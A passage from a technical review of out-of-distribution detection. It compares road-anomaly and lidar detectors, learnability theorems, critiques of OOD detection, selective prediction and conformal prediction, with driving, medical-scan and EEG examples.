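SAFe has the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, but it is not yet fast enough to use in a moving vehicle. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers 107 metres in that time. LARAD processes 13.8 images a second on a powerful desktop card, but its developers have only planned a version for vehicle hardware.

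de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, did measure speed on an embedded computer, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin. PixOOD, the detector they adapted, compares each small patch of an image with 1,000 stored examples per class and flags the patch if no class explains it. The original code processed about four images a second. After the researchers moved all the scoring to the graphics processor and optimised the software, it processed 75, three times their target of 25.

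The detector reached its highest speed, 75 images a second, with a version trained on railway scenes and images 640 pixels wide, but the researchers measured accuracy on roads at the full width of 2,048 pixels. The paper therefore doesn't establish how accurate the detector would be on roads at that speed. On railway images, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised the false-alarm rate from 30.1% to 37.4%.

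In the same study, de Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on LostAndFound, the collection from which Fishyscapes took its real photographs. Tests on LostAndFound normally score only the road region, where PixOOD's false-alarm rate was 1.8%. When the researchers scored the whole image, the rate rose to 70.5% and AP fell from 87.5% to 0.2%. Buildings, trees and sky caused the extra false alarms.

The road-only figure has some value because a vehicle can reasonably ignore a strange building. But the vehicle must first identify the road, and an error in doing so could make it miss an obstacle. Ignoring everything beside the road would also delay its response to an animal about to step onto it.

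### Adding lidar

Lidar results so far are poor, even though lidar measures an object's shape and distance directly, which should help with things that no camera model has learned. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) introduced what they believe is the first public dataset of road anomalies with both lidar and camera data. On its validation scenes, an ensemble of models had a false-alarm rate of 37.3% and an average precision (AP) of 6.9%, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

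DriveOSS adds scenes at night and in rain and snow, with unknown objects such as ladders, office chairs and fallen signs. These objects account for only about 308 lidar points per frame. Yan and colleagues set each detector's threshold on separate validation scenes, as a manufacturer would have to do. At its threshold, roughly one in 90 of the points LIDO flagged belonged to an unknown object.

Combining the sensors did not consistently improve detection. In one model, adding a camera improved the labelling of familiar scenes by 13.5 percentage points but lowered the AUROC of all five unfamiliarity scores. Yan and colleagues suggest that features tuned for known classes don't necessarily keep unknown objects separate. Neither dataset includes radar, the sensor most likely to help in smoke or fog. The DriveOSS models took 51 to 180 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, so the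 slowest could not process ten frames a second.

### A new country, or bad light

Laskar and colleagues tested the effect of changing the surroundings along with the unknown object. They trained detectors on either Indian roads or Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same Indian images.

UNO, one of the best methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, had a false-alarm rate of 3.0% after training in India and 92.9% after training in Europe. The gap was smaller when the threshold was set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, with a miss rate of 3% after training in India and 21% after training in Europe. The version trained in Europe still found most unknown pixels easily, but the last few were almost impossible to separate from ordinary streets. On video from a cheap dashcam, that version had a miss rate of 30%.

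Poor light had a similar effect. The false-alarm rate for RbA, a mask-level method, rose from 3.4% by day to 74.4% in conditions such as night, rain and fog, even though it was trained on Indian roads. Its AP fell by only about four points, so a manufacturer who looked only at AP would hardly notice the problem. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) also reports a large drop in performance for Mask2Anomaly in bad weather.

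SAFe's false-alarm rate was similar after training in India (17.7%) and Europe (16.9%), but its AP was 58.8% after training in India and only 32.1% after training in Europe. The false-alarm rate probably stayed stable because foundation models are trained on far more varied images than Cityscapes contains. After training in Europe, SAFe had a far lower false-alarm rate than UNO, but UNO had a higher AP, at 55.5%. The better choice therefore depends on how many misses a manufacturer can accept.

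### Detectors inside a driving system

Benchmarks of this kind score a detector's flags without a car that acts on them. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in a simulator where their decisions control the car. AutoAgent0 itself uses a vision-language model to supervise a driving model. The paper illustrates two dangerous encounters.

| Monitor | Animals crossing: no collision? | Pedestrian in lane: no collision? |
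|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Uncertainty of the driving model | No | No |
| Safe-distance rules (RSS) | No | Yes |
| Planning around obstacles (MPC) | No | Yes |
| AutoAgent0 | Yes | Yes |

The uncertainty monitor, the closest of these to an OOD detector, didn't trigger for the animals. The safe-distance rules detected the danger and requested braking, but the software that chooses between plans scored the original plan higher, so the car drove on. Uber's car in Tempe had a comparable problem, since its software labelled Elaine Herzberg an unknown object and then responded badly. Two encounters are weak evidence, particularly when the developers of the winning system picked them, and they can't be used to estimate how often each monitor would stop the car needlessly.

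*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict whether a driving model's plan will lead to a collision. It counts false alarms per minute instead of per image, which gives a better idea of how often they would occur while driving. The best monitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and between 71% and 84% with one every 30 seconds.

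At an average of 30 km/h, one false alarm every two minutes means one per kilometre. In the shuttle example, one needless stop per 100 km already caused too many injuries. The monitor would have to produce about 100 times fewer false alarms just to match that rate, and the test used only 50 minutes of recorded driving, too little to measure a rate that low. The test also couldn't count avoided collisions, because the warnings couldn't change what happened in the recordings.

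### Dangers without an unknown object

Small, distant objects are the clearest gap in the camera tests. On ISSU, RbA's F1 was 71% for large objects and 12% for the smallest group. Laskar and colleagues left out anything smaller than 7 by 7 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a concrete block 30 cm wide is only five pixels wide at 117 metres, too small to be included in the test. The parcel van in the EU example should start braking at that distance, because it needs 117 metres to stop from 110 km/h without braking hard.

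The overturned lorry from the same example falls under "truck", one of the 19 classes, so these benchmarks would probably count it as familiar. A detector that correctly flagged it as unusual would then score worse.

To address part of this problem, Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised LARAD's average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 pictures. The method still wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, and it did poorly on the small obstacles in Lost & Found, with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. It also processes one image at a time, so it can learn to flag a bin in the lane but not to recognize that a patrol car is weaving to hold back traffic.

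Some driving scenes are unfamiliar as a whole, even though no single object in them is. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that detectors designed for small unknown objects struggle when weather or sensors change the entire scene. A nearest-neighbour method separated Indian roads from familiar ones almost perfectly. A car could use this method's score to decide to slow down in an unfamiliar city, but not to determine which part of the scene, if any, is dangerous.

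Neither approach covers construction closures like those that caused problems for Waymo. ISSU labels traffic cones as unknown objects, so a detector can get a perfect score by marking every cone, whether the cones close the lane or just stand beside it.

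## Theoretical limits and criticism of out-of-distribution detection

Better methods should reduce some of the errors in these tests, but no detector could eliminate all of them. Learning theory gives conditions under which detection can succeed. Some critics argue that common detectors measure the wrong thing, or that OOD detection is the wrong goal.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a detector measures one feature of each scan, such as its brightness. On familiar scans, the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On OOD scans, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is the same. The detector flags a scan if the feature exceeds a threshold t. Its error rates are

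false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t), miss rate = Φ(t − 2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36% | 5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% |

The AUROC is 92%. A scan with a higher value of this feature is always more likely to be OOD, so a simple threshold is the best rule, and no method can improve on these figures using this feature alone.

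The threshold with the lowest error rate depends on how common OOD scans are. If they make up half of all scans, that threshold is 1, with an error rate of 15.9%. If they make up 1%, it is 3.3, which misses 90% of the OOD scans and has an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 1% for flagging nothing.

### What Fang and colleagues proved

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a method could learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds results for AUROC.

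In their setting, a method receives n labelled familiar examples and chooses a classifier from a fixed family, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The classifier then faces a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. It must label the familiar ones correctly and put the rest in one extra class. Its risk, R(h), is the average cost of its errors. Detection is learnable if some method A guarantees that

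E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration, in any proportions. Here S is the training set, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any classifier in the family could achieve.

A problem can therefore be learnable even if the best method still makes errors. In the bell-curve example, a method would only have to approach an error rate of 15.9% when half the scans are OOD, and 0.95% when 1% are. No method can do both, however many familiar scans it trains on, because those scans look the same in either case and the method must choose one threshold. A threshold of 1 gives 15.9% errors when 1% of scans are OOD, and a threshold of 3.3 gives 45% when half are.

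Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that detection must meet to be learnable. With α as the share of OOD inputs,

inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h).

The right side is zero in the example, because a classifier that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar scans and one that flags everything makes none on OOD scans. The left side is 15.9% at α = 0.5, so the overlap breaks the condition. The set of all possible distributions always includes some that overlap, so detection is not learnable over the whole set for any useful family of classifiers.

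OOD detection can be unlearnable even when OOD inputs never overlap with familiar ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a family in which each classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all OOD inputs fall on that number, no method can identify it from a finite set of familiar numbers. The example disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family contains an error-free classifier and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) over all non-overlapping distributions, where α is the proportion of inputs that are OOD. With 10% OOD inputs, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate from flagging nothing.

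### When detection is learnable

Guaranteeing OOD detection requires assumptions about the inputs. One such assumption is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A method can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size, the maker can calculate in advance how many examples will make false alarms acceptably rare. Otherwise, false alarms still become rare eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough in every case.

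Even when the number of training samples needed can be calculated, it may be too large to collect. Dividing each of 20 independent features into two ranges creates about a million combinations, far more than the number of scans used to train MD Anderson's liver model. There may also be no gap between the training data and scans of a new disease taken on the same scanner. Fang and colleagues call the theory of such near-OOD cases an open question.

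When familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, detection is also learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of classifiers is large enough. Digital images meet the first requirement only formally, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. A third set of conditions requires a finite number of familiar distributions and, for each one, a single classifier that is close to the best possible both on familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany them.

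These theorems describe worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier. A detector can work well for the scanners and diseases its maker anticipates. But the theorems rule out a detector that works for every conceivable input, so a maker's claim to detect "OOD inputs" means little unless the maker specifies which inputs it covers.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

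Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors measure the wrong things. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from trucks need not learn how cats differ from dogs. An image can also have features far from those of the training images, or receive a low-confidence prediction, and still come from the training distribution.

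In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It was about 95% accurate on the three known classes, but its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

To find out how much of the error was unavoidable, the researchers trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. Choosing the most useful features with hindsight raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one OOD collection made the method worse on others.

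Classifier confidence was an unreliable way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Classifiers had low confidence on some familiar photographs because they showed several objects and more than one label was correct. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also had high confidence on many OOD images. Across 14 models, the average miss rate was over 60% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

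The argument explains why these detectors fail, but it doesn't show that they always will. A new scanner may change the same features that the classifier uses, and distance-based methods did detect a new scanner in the brain-scan benchmark. Fang and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a large enough family of softmax or energy detectors makes OOD detection learnable. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' point that nothing in ordinary training steers a network toward a good detector.

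Later work attributes some of the failures to other causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, although the paper also found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict material properties, and distinguishes failures caused by weak detectors from those caused by uninformative features. In three of its five tasks, even a classifier trained on OOD examples scored about 50%, which suggests that a better detector using the same features would not have helped much.

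### Modelling the familiar data directly

A generative model can estimate how probable an input is under the familiar distribution. Li and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, and use the same two bell curves to show why. An accurate model of the familiar curve gives higher outlier scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, which yields an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model that places the familiar scans far to the left gives higher outlier scores to higher values, and reaches the full 92.1%.

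However, the absurd model does better only because the OOD scans happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the absurd model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. A maker who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect should prefer the accurate model.

Recent results are also more encouraging than Li and colleagues' own tests. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered electrical recordings of the brain (EEGs) to imitate equipment and processing errors. When they doubled the sampling rate from the 100 Hz used in training, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 38.3%. The best generative method scored 98.9%, but using only the model's probability for each recording scored 14.3%, so performance depends heavily on how a method uses the model. *DUO* (2026), which uses diffusion models,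 averaged 89.7% on image collections when it had no OOD examples to work with, and 92.0% when it could use some to choose its settings.

### Predicting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, would replace the goal altogether. They define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = the true answer},

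and argue that a monitor should flag everything outside it, whether or not the input is familiar.

They also consider the boundary of "OOD" arbitrary. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on unaltered photographs to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the researchers brightened them in three steps. Nothing in the images determines which step makes them OOD. Rejecting all the photographs after the first increase in brightness would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

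In a simulation with 27 OOD collections and two networks, a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests with semantically novel images, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The detector did worse on covariate shift, where it also rejected many correct answers. Real monitors also ranked differently when judged on detecting errors instead of OOD inputs, so a maker who picks the best OOD detector may not get the best error detector.

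An OOD detector can perform much worse than an error detector when a scanner change does not affect a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital uses a model to outline the liver on 1,000 scans from its old scanner and 1,000 from a new one, and 3% of the outlines are wrong for each scanner. A perfect OOD detector flags all 1,000 new scans. It catches 30 of the 60 errors and rejects 970 good outlines, which is no better than picking half the scans at random. An error detector with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch 48 errors and reject only 194 good outlines.

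But the hospital can't know that the new scanner is harmless until somebody checks the model's outlines on scans from it. Until then, the OOD flags are a useful reason to check a sample. If the sample shows no extra errors, the maker can add the new scanner's images to the detector's reference set to stop the flags.

Defining scope by correctness also has a weakness when a model is guessing. A model with two possible answers may be right about half the time on meaningless input, and Guérin and colleagues' ideal monitor would accept those correct guesses. No real monitor could identify them without solving the task itself, so rejecting all the meaningless input is safer.

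Researchers working on automated aircraft landing have adopted the idea of scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. This could catch an error on an image that looks ordinary, if the engineers have identified the right features.

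### Selective prediction and its weak point

The usual way to act on predicted errors is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The maker reports the share of inputs answered, called coverage, and the accuracy of those answers. Both figures come from labelled test data, so they apply only to similar inputs.

The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an error predictor relies on patterns in familiar data, so it is least reliable on inputs that do not follow them. Bomatter and Gouk measured this effect with a model that classifies EEGs as normal or abnormal. Half the recordings in the right-hand columns have the doubled sampling rate.

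| Rule for answering | Familiar: coverage | Familiar: accuracy | Half shifted: coverage | Half shifted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Answer if confident | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Answer if not flagged as OOD | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Apply both tests | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The figures imply that the confidence test accepted about 90% of the shifted recordings, a slightly higher share than for familiar ones, and that the model classified only about 55% of the accepted shifted recordings correctly. The OOD detector rejected nearly all the shifted recordings. On familiar recordings, however, it hardly improved accuracy, because it can't identify ordinary cases that are hard to classify.

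A device therefore needs both tests. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods optimised for OOD detection are generally poor at detecting failures. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) trains separate add-ons for different kinds of failure and then combines them, because learning to reject one kind better may make a model worse at rejecting another.

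Even a device that uses both tests can reject inputs because of a harmless shift. In the same study, filtering out fast brain waves had a smaller effect on the accuracy of a dementia classifier. A device that rejected every filtered recording would withhold many answers that were as good as usual.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. The maker takes n labelled calibration examples and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the target is for the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time, the maker sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q. With 999 examples, this is the 900th score. For a new scan, the device returns every label whose score is at most q. If the set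 contains both "disease" and "no disease", a clinician can decide.

The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is poor. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new scanner breaks this assumption. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the new scanner raises them all by one standard deviation. The cut-off stays at 1.28 standard deviations above the old mean, so the share of sets with the correct label falls from 90% to 61%. For a semantically novel input, the share is zero because the correct label isn't among the options.

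The guarantee also holds only on average. If a device reads 10,000 scans with 90% coverage, about 1,000 of its prediction sets may omit the correct label, and these could include the sets for all 100 scans of a rare anatomy.

A maker can use the same calculation to set the threshold of an OOD detector. This limits the average false-alarm rate on familiar inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data, but not the miss rate. The false-alarm rate can also differ from its target when the detector is used on patients who are not in the calibration data. Bomatter and Gouk set their detector's threshold on separate familiar recordings, aiming for 1% false alarms, and got 1.5% on new patients.

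### Training on wider data

A manufacturer can also train on more scanners, hospitals and diseases, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues favour models that tolerate mild covariate shift over models that only flag it. They also found that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. But on their harder test, even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, no detector could reduce the error to 5%.

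Training on OOD examples has drawbacks. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, and its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. In another, they gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters.

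Tolerance and detection can also conflict, because a model that learns to ignore differences between scanners may discard the information a detector needs to recognise a new scanner. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this under idealised assumptions. If every training image is an X-ray, being an X-ray doesn't help to distinguish one disease from another, so an ideally compressed model retains no information about it. Such a model could fail to detect that a later image isn't an X-ray.

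Their remedy is to first run a separate, broadly pre-trained network that has not been retrained on the narrow task. Used alone, such a network had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other fields but 79.7% on new classes within the same field. Because 79.7% would be too high under either meaning of FPR95, images that pass the first network go to a second detector, which uses the features of the task's own model. That detector still has the problem Li and colleagues describe, since the model may never have learned what distinguishes a new disease from the ones it was trained on.
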